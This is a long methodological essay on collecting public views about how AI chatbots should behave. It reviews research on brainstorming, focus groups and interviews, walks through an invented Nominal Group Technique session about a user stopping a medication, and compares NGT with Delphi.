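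Stroebe and Diehl criticised the analysis in the same year. The effect of an experimenter's presence is hard to explain by blocking, because it does not make anyone wait longer. But the experiments in a meta-analysis differ in many ways, so a pattern across them is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that deliberately varies the wait. The experiment with lights varied the wait, and Osten's much larger one also varied the amount of blocking. The most reasonable reading is that blocking causes most of the loss and social pressure adds to it, especially when someone in authority is watching. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research, also calls blocking the major cause.

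Offner and colleagues (1996), however, found that groups with a facilitator produced more ideas than groups without one, and about as many as nominal groups. Their members still had to speak one at a time, so if waiting were the whole problem, a facilitator should not have been able to solve it. The researchers also added pauses to counteract blocking, but these had no important effect. Perhaps a good facilitator keeps people from relaxing while others talk, which would fit Diehl and Stroebe's suggestion about motivation. This one result does not outweigh the many experiments in which groups did worse, but few of those experiments used a facilitator. A well-run public forum may therefore lose fewer ideas than a laboratory group of students left to themselves.

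Groups can also produce fewer ideas for reasons other than waiting to speak. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Kohn and Smith in which groups typed their ideas into a chat window. Nominal groups, whose members worked alone, still produced more ideas, in more categories, possibly because other people's ideas had narrowed what the chat groups thought about.

The time limit also matters. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx found in 1999 that groups without time pressure made up for blocking by continuing for longer. This might suit a small group of volunteers with a free afternoon, but it is expensive for an organiser who pays participants, because ten extra minutes with a group of eight means paying for 80 more minutes of people's time.

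Some researchers doubt that the number of ideas is the right test. Sutton and Hargadon argued in 1996 that it was too early to call face-to-face brainstorming ineffective, and Rietzschel agrees that a group's purpose is to find a few good ideas, so researchers should also examine which ideas it selects. He describes a 2003 experiment by Putman and Paulus in which people generated ideas alone or in groups of three, and then everyone met in threes to choose the best five. Those who had started alone had more ideas to choose from and picked more original ones, though not more feasible ones. They did so because their pool of ideas was better, since they were no better at recognising their best ideas. This supports having people write down ideas alone before a meeting, but it does not show that they should also choose alone.

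### Why groups believe they do better

People still believe in group brainstorming partly because they compare a group with one person working alone. They see the long list the group produced, but never the longer list the same people would have produced separately. Most people can also remember a time when someone else's remark gave them an idea, so it seems like common sense that groups produce more ideas.

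Members may also take credit for ideas that were not theirs. Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin (1992) showed people the pooled ideas from their interacting or nominal group and asked which ones they had suggested and which had occurred to them. The results generally supported the hypothesis that people who have worked in a group find it harder to tell their own ideas from other people's. People will tend to make these errors in their own favor, since most of us like to think well of our performance.

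Group members are also satisfied with their performance because they don't notice their failures, and this satisfaction supports the belief too. According to Jarrett, Nijstad and colleagues suggest that conversation gives members a sense of continuous activity, so they feel that the group is making progress even while they contribute nothing themselves. Members may also be satisfied because they can see how difficult everyone else finds the task.

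In SIAM, failed searches for ideas reduce persistence as well as satisfaction. Someone writing alone who repeatedly fails to think of another norm statement may give up early, even after writing more than a member of a discussion group would have said. Organisers can reduce this risk by setting a fixed writing period, as the experiments did, and telling participants in advance that long gaps between ideas are normal.

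## Does the finding hold for opinions and values?

Researchers who study brainstorming ask people to think up solutions, but an organiser who collects norm statements wants to know what people believe. When Diehl and Stroebe asked schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and guest workers, a boy might well have answered that employers should pay for language classes, which is close to a norm statement. But the researchers didn't need to know whether he believed it. A norm statement is useful only if somebody holds the view, so the brainstorming results may not carry over.

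### Grounds for doubt

People often recall values they already hold rather than invent new ones. Someone who objects to chatbots that pretend to be human probably held that view before she arrived. She can state it in one turn and is unlikely to forget it while two other people speak. According to the SIAM model, waiting to speak is harmful because it interrupts the search for further ideas. A discussion should therefore lose few of the views people arrive with, but more of those they would have reached after some thought. Those later views matter too, because the lists that Weller and colleagues collected became much poorer when they kept only each person's first three answers.

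Other views may not occur to people until somebody else speaks. In *Individual interviews and focus groups in patients with rheumatoid arthritis*, Coenen, Stamm and colleagues (2011) quote a group in which two patients said they had been forced to give up swimming, and a third then said that the real problem was no longer being able to cycle. The third patient might not have thought of cycling if asked a general question. Griffin and Hauser describe needs that few customers mention, usually because they don't imagine anyone could meet them, but that most consider important once somebody points them out. If some values are like this, people writing alone will miss them.

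Discussion can also change what people say for worse reasons. In *Getting the Focus and the Group*, Kidd and Parshall (2000) draw on their own focus groups about injuries at work to warn that members may change their statements to avoid conflict or because others argue more passionately. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a participant has worked out their own view or gone along with someone else's.

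It also matters whose views the statements express. In brainstorming, a repeated idea adds nothing, and a good idea is equally good whoever suggests it. But a developer collecting public views learns from repetition that a concern is common, and may learn more from ten statements by ten people than from twenty by the two most talkative. A method that produces a shorter list could therefore still be better if more kinds of people contributed.

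### Lists and private disclosures

Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, tested two of these points at once. They randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to either one of 40 focus groups (310 men) or an individual interview (40 men). The same woman ran every session and asked the same 13 questions. Namey and colleagues had used these sessions a year earlier to compare costs.

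One question asked participants to list the most common health problems in the city's African American community. FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, by a colleague of the researchers, reports that 31 different problems came up in the 40 interviews and 32 in the 40 focus groups. The combined list had 36 problems, so 27 came up in both settings, four only in interviews and five only in focus groups.

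Both methods produced about 0.8 different problems per session. Per man, the interviews produced 0.78 and the focus groups 0.10, but this almost eightfold gap exaggerates the difference. To match the interviews' rate, the 310 men in the focus groups would have had to name 242 different common health problems, and there probably aren't that many. Both methods had nearly exhausted the topic, so the extra men in the groups could only repeat what others had said.

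A fairer comparison is how many people each method needs to reach the same point. Namey and colleagues found that 80% of the themes in the whole conversation had appeared after a median of 8 interviews or 3 focus groups. Three groups contained about 23 men, so focus groups needed roughly three times as many people. Interviews were still clearly more efficient for producing a long list of themes, but by much less than eight to one.

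The results for sensitive information seem to favour focus groups instead. Guest and colleagues also looked for moments when a man volunteered something highly personal, taboo, illegal or stigmatised about his own life, and identified ten kinds of disclosure. All ten came up in more focus groups than interviews, four of them significantly more, and two came up only in groups. Mental illness, for example, came up in 15 groups and 6 interviews. FHI 360 suggests that one man's openness may make others more comfortable. It also reports the researchers' point that the interviewer was a white woman, and that the Black men in the study may have found it harder to talk to her alone than in a group.

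However, Guest and colleagues counted sessions rather than men, and a focus group offers almost eight chances for somebody to disclose something. Six of the 40 interviewed men, or 15%, mentioned mental illness. If men in groups of eight had been exactly as willing, and had decided independently, the chance of at least one disclosure in a group would have been

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

That would predict disclosures in about 29 of the 40 groups, nearly twice the 15 observed. So the men in groups may have been less willing to speak about mental illness than the men interviewed. Six disclosures are too few to be sure of this, because the true rate among interviewed men could have been as low as about 6%, which would predict 16 groups. The count also misses any second or third disclosure in the same group, and such repeats are likely if one man's disclosure encourages others to speak.

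*Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, a later study, allows a similar check. Researchers randomly assigned recently pregnant women to interviews or focus groups. Of those interviewed in person, 42% disclosed something sensitive, such as drinking during pregnancy. At that rate, 93% of five-person groups would include at least one disclosure. Five of the six in-person groups did, so there is no sign that being in a group made women more candid.

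Groups still have the advantage of including more people. If one person in fifty holds a view, 40 interviews have a 45% chance of including nobody who holds it. For 310 group participants, the chance is 0.2%. Even if only half of those who held the view were willing to mention it in a group, the chance of never hearing it would be about 4%. This could explain why two kinds of disclosure appeared only in the groups. An organiser who can run only a fixed number of sessions may therefore hear more rare experiences from groups, even if each participant is less forthcoming.

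### Opinions, suggestions and needs

A list of common health problems is a matter of fact, but the marketing researcher Edward Fern came closer to norm statements in 1982 because he counted opinions, attitudes and beliefs as ideas. According to Asquith (1994), in *Factors That Impact the Outcomes of Focus Group Sessions*, Fern found that individual interviews generated more ideas than focus groups with a comparable number of people. Groups of eight produced more ideas than groups of four, and focus groups did no better than discussions without a moderator. Kidd and Parshall object that his participants had little emotional stake in the topic. People who feel strongly about a subject may have more to say in a group, or may be more afraid to say it, so it is unclear which way the result would change.

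Asquith retested some of Fern's findings with 96 people, who discussed their television habits in groups of 4, 8 or 12. Each person contributed fewer ideas in the larger groups, but group size explained only 6% of the variation between people. People's ratings of how involved they had felt were a far better predictor, but they gave these ratings after the discussion, and those who had talked a lot probably felt involved because of it.

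Suggestions for improving a service also resemble norm statements, since they describe what others should do. In *Focus versus nominal group interviews*, de Ruyter (1996) collected such suggestions from customers in groups of five, seven and ten. Some were ordinary focus groups, while others used a structured format that, like the Nominal Group Technique, keeps conversation to a minimum while members generate ideas. The structured groups produced significantly more suggestions. This is close to what the brainstorming research would predict, even though the suggestions were ordinary customers' wishes rather than inventive solutions.

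Griffin and Hauser also found no sign that office-equipment customers in focus groups stimulated one another's thinking. The groups revealed no more needs per hour than interviews did. Two two-hour groups revealed 67% of the full list of needs, while four one-hour interviews revealed 72%. The customers were not randomly assigned, and the comparison covers only one type of product.

Two further studies reached opposite conclusions. Coenen and colleagues asked patients with rheumatoid arthritis about their problems in daily life and matched the answers to categories in the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability. Five focus groups with 25 patients produced 188 categories, while interviews with 13 patients produced 102. The groups also covered 26 of the classification's 30 chapters, while the interviews covered 16. In a second version, the researchers named each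 chapter, such as self-care, before asking about it. Groups with 24 patients then produced 231 categories, and interviews with 8 patients produced 110.

The groups had at least about twice as many patients as the interviews, which accounts for part of the gap. But the groups also produced more categories per hour of conversation. With open questions, they talked for 6 hours and 48 minutes in total and produced about 28 categories an hour, while the interviews lasted 5 hours and 46 minutes in total and produced about 18 an hour. This is the best evidence here that patients remind one another of things, but it is not conclusive, because the groups met in Munich and the interviews took place in Vienna with a different interviewer.

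Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, asked patients, relatives, medical staff and policy experts for their views on hospital care for brain haemorrhage and on a new device for operating on it. They randomly chose whether to invite each person to a focus group or an interview. The 18 people in focus groups raised 34 themes, and the 17 people in interviews raised 58. Nineteen themes came up only in interviews, including which patients a future trial should admit and how doctors should obtain consent in an emergency. These two themes concern what somebody ought to do, so they are closer to norm statements than a list of symptoms is.

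A third set of 43 people answered an online survey, whose questions mostly offered fixed options followed by space for comments, and raised 42 themes. Like the members of a nominal group, they never met. The survey took the researchers 81 hours, the focus groups 95 and the interviews 315, including 140 for transcription. One researcher conducted all the interviews and coded the material from all three methods, so he may have noticed finer distinctions in conversations he remembered.

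### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Focus groups | Interviews | Items per person, groups and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues, common health problems | 32 from 310 men | 31 from 40 men | 0.10 and 0.78 |
| *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, themes about pregnancy | 85 from 123 women | 85 from 48 women | 0.7 and 1.8 |
| Woudstra and colleagues, themes about care and a device | 34 from 18 people | 58 from 17 people | 1.9 and 3.4 |
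| Coenen and colleagues, open questions | 188 from 25 patients | 102 from 13 patients | 7.5 and 7.8 |
| Coenen and colleagues, with chapter names | 231 from 24 patients | 110 from 8 patients | 9.6 and 13.8 |

Interviews have the higher figure per person in every row, but this measure favors the smaller sample because later participants mostly repeat earlier ones. Only Woudstra and colleagues had samples of similar size. With open questions, Coenen and colleagues found almost equal figures per person, although the groups had nearly twice as many patients. If both methods had used 13 patients, the groups might well have had the higher figure.

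Much of the remaining disagreement may come from how long each person could speak. In Coenen and colleagues' study, interviews with open questions lasted 26 minutes on average, while each member of a five-person group had at most about 16 minutes. In Woudstra and colleagues' study, most interviews lasted an hour and many people had two interviews, while people in groups had roughly 12 minutes each over two sessions. Interviews had a large advantage when they gave people much more time than groups did, and little or none when the times were similar. With so few studies, this is only a pattern, but it also fits Griffin and Hauser's result.

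More time does not help indefinitely. Woudstra and colleagues interviewed 11 people a second time to get their reactions to what others had said. These interviews produced no new themes, while the second round of focus groups produced three.

The breadth of the question also matters. Guest and colleagues asked participants to name common health problems and soon stopped hearing new answers, which hides differences between methods. The women in the pregnancy study likewise raised the same 85 themes in groups as in interviews. What AI systems should do is a much broader question, so differences between methods are more likely to show.

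The rule for when to stop holding sessions can also distort the comparison. Coenen and colleagues stopped once two sessions in a row raised no new items from a standard list of arthritis problems. A short conversation with one patient is more likely to raise nothing new than a long one with five, so the rule tends to end a series of interviews after fewer people than a series of group sessions. They acknowledge that more interviews might have produced more categories.

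All of these results are also harder to apply to solitary writing, because an interviewer asks follow-up questions and may bring up topics that earlier participants raised. If interviews beat focus groups, the reason could be the absence of other participants or the presence of a skilled interviewer. An organiser who replaces a focus group with a blank form removes the other participants but doesn't add an interviewer.

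Item counts also don't show that groups treat common and rare views differently. Judith Robinson, a research consultant, compared 10 focus groups of eight people with 40 interviews, on choosing a fast-food restaurant and on environmental concerns. She classed a response as common if it came up in at least 15% of the interviews. Both methods produced the same number of common responses. But the groups raised them earlier and discussed them for longer, while rare responses came late and received little time. In interviews, common and rare responses were spread throughout the conversation. So a group that runs out of time will tend to miss rare views first, and any that do come up may be passing remarks without reasons.

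The brainstorming result probably holds for norm statements too, but more weakly. People who answer separately are likely to produce a longer list than they would in conversation, particularly if the organiser wants many statements from each of them. Talking together should shorten the list less when everyone has only one or two things to say. It is less clear whether conversation brings out views that people would never have written down but would still endorse afterwards.

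### An experiment that would test it directly

None of these researchers asked what AI systems should do, and most of them compared focus groups with interviews rather than with writing. A direct test would randomly assign people to different methods, put the same question about AI to all of them, and count the norm statements. It could use four arms, each lasting 40 minutes:

- people write statements alone, and the researchers pool them in sets of six
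- six people talk with a facilitator
- six people write alone for 15 minutes and then talk
- an interviewer questions people one at a time, and the researchers pool their statements in sets of six

The first two arms test whether the loss found in brainstorming also occurs with norms. The third shows what discussion adds once people have written down their own views. The researchers could use the fourth to separate the effect of follow-up questions from that of being alone.

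Forty sets of six in each arm would require 960 people, about as many as Anthropic and OpenAI each recruited for their public exercises. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference that two arms could reliably reveal is about

2.8 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.63

standard deviations in the number of ideas per set. The losses in brainstorming experiments were usually much larger. A loss half this size could still matter to an organiser, but detecting it would take about four times as many people.

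The main outcome would be the number of different ideas in each set of six, counted by coders who do not know which arm a statement came from. A second outcome should measure the loss of minority views. To learn what participants thought beforehand, the researchers could ask them a week earlier to agree or disagree privately with about forty positions on AI. They could then check how often a position held by only one member of a set appeared among that set's statements. Because the questionnaire might itself suggest ideas to participants, only a random half of the sets in each arm should receive it in advance.

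Two weeks later, participants from every arm would privately rate a sample of the statements, including those from their own set. If people still endorse a view they first expressed during a discussion, and people from other arms endorse it too although none of them wrote it down, then discussion brought out a view that writing did not. If the speakers no longer agree with it, they were probably going along with the group.

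Each set could also do an ordinary brainstorming task on the same subject, such as listing ways to reduce bad medical advice from chatbots, with the two tasks in random order. The researchers could then see whether conversation suppresses fewer ideas when people state values than when the same people invent solutions.

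## How to run a Nominal Group Technique session on AI behaviour

According to *An Empirical Test of the Nominal Group Technique* (Stephenson, 1978), Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the Nominal Group Technique (NGT) at the University of Wisconsin in 1968, after studying how citizens could help to plan community programmes. NGT has four stages: silent writing, round robin, clarification and private vote. This section illustrates them with an invented session in which seven people consider what a chatbot should do when a user wants to stop taking a medicine.

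### Wording the question

The invented session uses the question "What should a chatbot do, or not do, when a user says they want to stop taking a prescribed medicine?" With a broader question, such as "How should AI behave?", people will also write about job losses and electricity bills, which no instruction to a model can fix. Nearly everyone will answer yes to a narrower one, such as "Should a chatbot tell people to ask a doctor before they stop a medicine?"

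One guide, *Nominal Group Technique*, recommends writing a few sample answers before the session to see whether they have the right scope and level of abstraction. For norm statements, an organiser can check whether each sample makes sense after the words "A chatbot should". Answers at different levels of abstraction are hard to rank later. Stephenson describes a 1977 project that used NGT to find the important factors in choosing sites for nuclear power plants. Its organiser warned that a group might list one general ecological factor beside six specific ones about water, and that nobody could compare these factors on the same scale.

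The leader shows the question in writing and reads it aloud. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998), a users' guide based on the inventors' handbook, warns leaders not to explain the task in so much detail that they suggest answers.

### Choosing the group and the timetable

Dunham puts five to nine people at each table. Other researchers go up to 12, but every extra member makes the round robin longer. *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) also found that people in groups of eleven felt less free to contribute than people in groups of seven. A large turnout is better divided among several tables. Middletown, Ohio, which began using NGT for public meetings in 1974, put eight to ten residents at each table with a trained leader.

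The organiser also has to decide who to group together. Smith, Cartwright and colleagues (2024), in *Use of nominal group technique methods in the virtual setting*, ran separate groups for junior ward staff and hospital leaders because they feared that the leaders would intimidate the others. They had no direct evidence for this choice, but it seems sensible. For the question about medicines, it would mean putting patients and doctors in separate groups.

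*Nominal Group*, a guide from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, allows 60 to 90 minutes for the whole meeting. A 90-minute session might have 10 minutes for the introduction, 10 for writing, 15 for the round robin, 40 for clarification and 15 for ranking and counting.

### Writing in silence

Everyone writes short answers in silence. Ordinary groups lose many ideas because people have to wait their turn to speak, and writing avoids this. Dunham allows five minutes and Van de Ven ten to twenty. Five is probably too short for norm statements, since people's first few answers tend to be obvious.

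Dunham wants the leader to write ideas too, as an example to the others, and to contribute them like any other member. A leader who works for the company whose chatbot is under discussion can still write a list but should keep it private.

Talk is the main danger at this stage. If somebody remarks that the chatbot should obviously send people to a doctor, some members will copy the idea and others will leave it out because they think it has been covered. The leader should stop such remarks at once. If the same unusual phrase appears on several sheets, that suggests people talked or looked at one another's work.

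In the invented session, the seven people write 19 entries:

| Participant | "A chatbot should…" |
|---|---|
| Ruth | tell them to see their doctor first; warn about stopping suddenly; not scare them |
| Tom | say talk to a doctor or pharmacist; never give a plan for cutting down |
| Nadia | ask why they want to stop; explain what could happen if they stop; check that nobody is pushing them to stop |
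| Owen | not lecture, it's their body; give the side effects of staying on it too |
| Jean | send them to a doctor; say if it isn't sure; give an emergency number if they feel very ill |
| Samir | ask the reason, it might be money; help them write questions for the doctor; tell them the risks of stopping |
| Lucy | tell them to get urgent help if it gets bad; not lecture; never say it's fine to stop |

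### Recording the ideas in turn

The leader now goes round the table, takes one idea from each person, and writes it on a flip chart with a number. The rounds continue until the lists run out. Nobody comments on the ideas yet. Taking one idea at a time keeps a person with a long list from filling the chart before others have spoken, and after a few rounds people pay less attention to who suggested what. Members may pass and rejoin later, and may add new ideas that the chart brings to mind.

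Dunham tells leaders to record each idea in the member's exact words. A leader who rewords Nadia's last entry as "ask about their situation" drops her point about pressure, and Nadia may be too polite to object.

Members don't repeat an idea that is already on the chart, though they can offer a variation. This saves time but hides how common an idea is. Three people in the example thought of sending the user to a doctor or pharmacist, but the chart lists the idea only once. The organiser should therefore collect the sheets at the end.

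A fifteen-minute round robin allows about 30 half-minute turns. Smith and colleagues stopped theirs when time ran out, and acknowledge that they may have missed useful suggestions. The missed ideas come from the people with the longest lists, and may well be the less obvious ones.

### Clarifying without persuading

The 19 entries have become 13 items on the chart, so a 40-minute discussion allows about three minutes for each. Too many items make this stage superficial. Bitsch, Ferris and Lee (2009), in *Extension Teams Collecting Industry-Specific Stakeholder Input*, adapted NGT for meetings with Michigan's dairy industry. Their sessions averaged about 103 items after an hour of clarification, or about 35 seconds per item.

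The group discusses the items so that everybody understands each one before ranking them. In the invented session, the leader asks whether "not scare them" and "not lecture" mean the same thing. Ruth means that a chatbot should give its warnings calmly, while Owen means that it should stop repeating them once the user has decided, so the two items stay separate. The group does merge "warn about stopping suddenly" with "explain what could happen if they stop", which leaves 12 statements. Samir asks the leader to add "for example because of cost" to Nadia's question about reasons, since his note mentioned money. Smith and colleagues caution against merging items into broader categories, because the detail disappears.

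Guides disagree about who should explain an item. University of Wisconsin Extension (2016) lets the person who suggested it explain it. Dunham lets any member explain it, which protects people who would rather not reveal that an idea was theirs. If Nadia's statement comes from something that happened in her family, she may not want to say so, but she may also be the person at the table who understands it best.

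Clarification easily turns into persuasion. Dunham's script even invites members to disagree and to comment on how important an item is. The stricter South Australian guide limits the discussion to clarifying ideas, without dismissing them or settling differences. A member might ask "What would the chatbot actually say?" to clarify an item, but "Would anybody really want that?" is an argument against it. The leader should move to the next item when members start defending items or return to one they have already covered.

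An experiment by Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, suggests how much such remarks can affect a vote. Twenty-eight students in four small groups listed ways to improve campus parking and voted on them. They then met as one group to discuss the ideas and vote again. Burton had arranged for two of the students to criticise two ideas of average popularity, which fell from fifth and sixth place to eighth and ninth. Across the ideas discussed, each minute of favourable talk went with a gain of about 3 points, and each minute of criticism with a loss of nearly 5.

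This was one experiment with two test ideas, and people may reasonably change their votes when they hear a good objection. But the two critics were following instructions, so the ideas apparently lost support because of opinions that perhaps nobody held. Burton suggests dropping the discussion when openness is essential, and notes that a leader who polices negative comments becomes a judge of the ideas.

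Dropping the discussion has a drawback, though. *Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* reports a test with nine planning teams that included research and marketing staff. A purely nominal process brought their votes together but did not produce much team spirit, while a process that added discussion did both. Members of the public who meet once need team spirit less, but they do need to understand one another's statements. A reasonable compromise is to vote privately before and after the discussion and publish both results, so readers can see which statements lost support after people talked about them.

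### Ranking in private

Each person picks the five most important statements and writes each on a card. They give 5 points to the most important and 1 to the least important. They then give 4 to the most important of the remaining three, 2 to the less important of the last two, and 3 to the card left over. Most people find this easier than putting five cards in order at once. The leader shuffles everyone's cards before somebody reads out the scores, so nobody can tell who voted for what.

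Seven people with 15 points each have 105 points to give. In the invented session they give them as follows:

| "A chatbot should…" | Written by | Points given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the user to see a doctor or pharmacist first | Ruth, Tom, Jean | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 23 |
| explain the risks of stopping, especially suddenly | Ruth, Nadia, Samir | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 22 |
| say how to get urgent help if the user feels very ill | Jean, Lucy | 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 16 |
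| ask why the user wants to stop, for example because of cost | Nadia, Samir | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 13 |
| not lecture the user | Owen, Lucy | 5, 3, 1 | 9 |
| never give a plan for cutting down | Tom | 4, 1 | 5 |
| check that nobody is pushing the user to stop | Nadia | 5 | 5 |
| give the side effects of staying on the medicine too | Owen | 4 | 4 |
| help the user write questions for the doctor | Samir | 2, 1 | 3 |
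| say if it isn't sure | Jean | 2 | 2 |
| never say it's fine to stop | Lucy | 1, 1 | 2 |
| give warnings calmly | Ruth | 1 | 1 |

If the organiser keeps only the top five, Nadia's statement about pressure is dropped. She ranked it first, but one person can give a statement at most 5 points, and the fifth-ranked statement got 9. The people it would protect, such as someone whose husband disapproves of her antidepressants, may be rare in any group of seven. An organiser who wants to keep such statements has to read the whole list.

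A low score also doesn't mean that people disagree with a statement. All seven participants may think a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, but six of them may care more about five other things. Participants can rank their priorities but can't register opposition. If the organiser only wants to collect varied statements, they can stop before the vote, which University of Wisconsin Extension considers worthwhile in itself.

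Near-duplicates distort the result too. If "see a doctor" and "ask a pharmacist" had stayed separate on the chart, they might have split the 23 points and both finished lower. Ties and thinly spread points are a sign that near-duplicates have split the vote or that the list is too long.

### A study of patients' views on AI

Researchers have already used the method to ask about AI, though not about rules for a model. Musbahi, Syed and colleagues (2021) held four groups of seven people at Imperial College London for *Public patient views of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They recruited through patient-involvement mailing lists, excluded people with a background in healthcare or computing, and chose half the participants from volunteers over 50 and half from younger ones. People who join such lists are probably more interested in healthcare than most.

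Each session opened with a short recorded talk about AI in COVID-19 triage, breast cancer screening, skin cancer and eye disease. Participants then silently wrote down benefits and concerns. Three people still confused AI with robotics after the talk, so the facilitators had to explain the difference. In the silent stage, the four groups produced 13 benefits and 15 concerns in total.

Participants ranked faster health services first among the benefits, followed by greater accuracy. They ranked data security as the top concern, ahead of biased or poor data and the loss of human contact. The introductory talk may have influenced these results, since all four of its examples involved triage or diagnosis, where speed and accuracy are the obvious benefits.

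Participants listed job losses and the role of AI in end-of-life care as concerns, but neither reached any group's top five in the ranking. More surprisingly, 17 of the 28 participants worried during the discussion that reliance on AI would harm the training and skills of medical staff, but this concern did not reach a top five either. The ranking can leave out a concern that most participants share if few of them consider it one of the most urgent.

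Members ranked their choices two or three times in all and discussed each person's ranking with the group between rounds, so the rankings were not fully private. Burton's result suggests that a few critical remarks could have changed the final order.

A developer would also have trouble using the answers. Concern about losing human contact might call for a chatbot that offers to connect people with a nurse, or one that refuses to deliver bad news, and the ranking does not show which. Other concerns, such as companies with hidden agendas, are matters for regulators. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) came closer to rules in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* by asking 47 Australians under what conditions AI in healthcare is acceptable. They used open dialogue groups, but a facilitator could ask the same kind of question in an NGT session.

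### Meeting online

Smith and colleagues ran two NGT groups by video, with 12 and 7 healthcare staff, to choose ways to improve how hospitals respond to patients whose condition is getting worse. Participants switched off their cameras and microphones to write and to vote, which gave them more privacy than sitting at a shared table would. A facilitator typed the ideas into a document on a shared screen. Participants ranked the ideas with an online polling tool that rejected invalid answers, such as two first choices.

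The format needed extra staff. Of the four facilitators, one led the meeting, one typed, and two answered technical questions. Smith and colleagues consider at least a leader and a separate note-taker essential. They also recommend a pilot session, and a test call for anyone unsure of the technology.

Organisers can't easily see who else is in a participant's room. Two colleagues who join from the same office may talk during the silent stage without anyone noticing, so Smith and colleagues asked people to use their own device in a private place. They also had trouble with attendance, as 12 of the 31 people they recruited did not take part and six of them gave no notice.

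The South Australian guide states that traditional sessions have better outcomes than online ones. Smith and colleagues had no face-to-face group for comparison, so they do not know whether meeting in person would have changed their results. Video lets organisers include shift workers and people who live far apart, which may matter more than a modest loss of quality.

### How NGT compares with discussion and Delphi

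The best-known test of NGT comes from its inventors, Van de Ven and Delbecq, who had an interest in the outcome. In 1974 they compared it with ordinary discussion and with the written rounds of Delphi. The task was to list what dormitory counsellors at a large Midwestern university should do, which is much closer to writing norm statements than most brainstorming tasks are. Stephenson describes the study in detail.

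The researchers formed 60 groups of seven, 20 each for NGT, Delphi and interacting groups. Each group had two staff members from student affairs, one counsellor, two student residents and two dormitory officers, so the result would affect the participants. NGT groups produced significantly more unique ideas than interacting groups, but did not differ significantly from Delphi groups in the number of ideas. Members of NGT groups were significantly more satisfied than participants in the Delphi and interacting groups, who were about equally satisfied.

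The costs differed more between Delphi and the two kinds of meeting than between the meetings themselves:

| | NGT | Interacting groups | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' hours per group | 4.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Cost per group | $11.50 | $11.00 | $22.00 |
| Hours per participant | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Time to finish | 4 evenings | 4 evenings | 5 months |

Satisfaction was again a poor guide to output. In NGT groups, its correlation with the number of ideas was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 groups.

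The experiment cannot show which part of NGT helped, because NGT groups wrote silently, used a flip chart and voted, while the interacting groups did not have to do any of these. It also did not include people who wrote alone and never met. Rotter and Portugal had tested that in 1969 with 32 groups of four students. Those who worked alone for the whole session found more solutions than those who spent half of it in a group, who in turn found more than those who spent all of it in a group. An organiser who only wants a long list can therefore have people work alone, without a meeting.

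One experiment found no advantage for NGT. In 1975 Green asked 70 students, in groups of five, to name the problems with a course they were taking. NGT groups and interacting groups listed about the same number. Green left out the discussion stage, but that is unlikely to explain the result, since groups discuss ideas after listing most of them. A better explanation may be that the students all knew the course well and soon ran out of problems to name. NGT probably helps most with questions that people haven't already discussed.

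### When Delphi is the better choice

Delphi suits people who cannot meet at the same time or can spare only half an hour each, as long as the organiser can wait. It also suits groups in which some members have power over others, because participants can remain anonymous to each other. Nurses might say things about medicines in a Delphi that they would not say in front of a hospital director.

For the question about stopping a medicine, the organiser would first send everyone the open question and ask for statements with reasons. Staff would merge the answers into one list. In the next round, participants would rate each statement and comment on it. If they still disagreed, the organiser would run a further round, showing them the group's ratings and the main reasons on each side and letting them revise their own ratings.

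Delphi took five months in 1974. Online questionnaires can shorten it a great deal, but participants can still be misunderstood. If staff summarise Nadia's statement badly, she can't correct them until the next round, and by then the others have rated the wrong idea. Van de Ven found that the lack of clarification and feedback hindered his Delphi groups.

Written feedback may also distort people's judgement less than talk does. Boje and Murnighan had 324 students estimate quantities, such as the diameter of Jupiter, three times each. Between attempts, students in Delphi groups read one another's answers and reasons, while those in NGT groups discussed them. The NGT groups were significantly less accurate, although their members liked the method best. Averaging the answers of people who worked alone was at least as accurate as Delphi. The NGT groups did not hold the usual final vote, and norm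 statements have no correct answer, so the result is useful here only as a warning that participants may sway one another.

Where people are deeply divided, organisers can use a variant called Policy Delphi. According to *The Delphi Technique*, it aims to give policymakers the strongest opposing views to consider, not to reach consensus. That would suit a question such as whether a chatbot should ever help a user plan a gradual reduction in dose. A developer would learn more from the best case on each side than from a ranking in which one side narrowly won.

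## What happens when people read others' statements before writing their own

In an NGT session, people finish their own lists before they see anyone else's. On many online platforms, participants instead read and vote on other people's statements before they write any. Reading first can change what they write in two opposite ways.

Reading others' statements can remind a participant of a view she would not otherwise have thought of, or it can lead her to write a variation on someone else's view instead of one of her own. Suppose she reads that a chatbot should not keep children talking late at night. She may remember that she has always disliked apps that make it hard to stop, and write a statement about that. Or she may write another statement about children and never mention her objection to employers who read their staff's conversations with chatbots. The organiser can't tell which happened,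 because both statements look reasonable.

### Values that people forget to mention

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how much people leave out when they write unaided. They asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked the ones they had already written down in their own words.

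| Participants and decision | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 MBA students, choice of business school | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students, choice of business school | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 MBA students, choice of summer internship | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

All three groups had listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. The students choosing an internship did no better than the others, although they were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through. Many of the omitted objectives were important. When the executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, 35% gave first place to an objective they had not listed.

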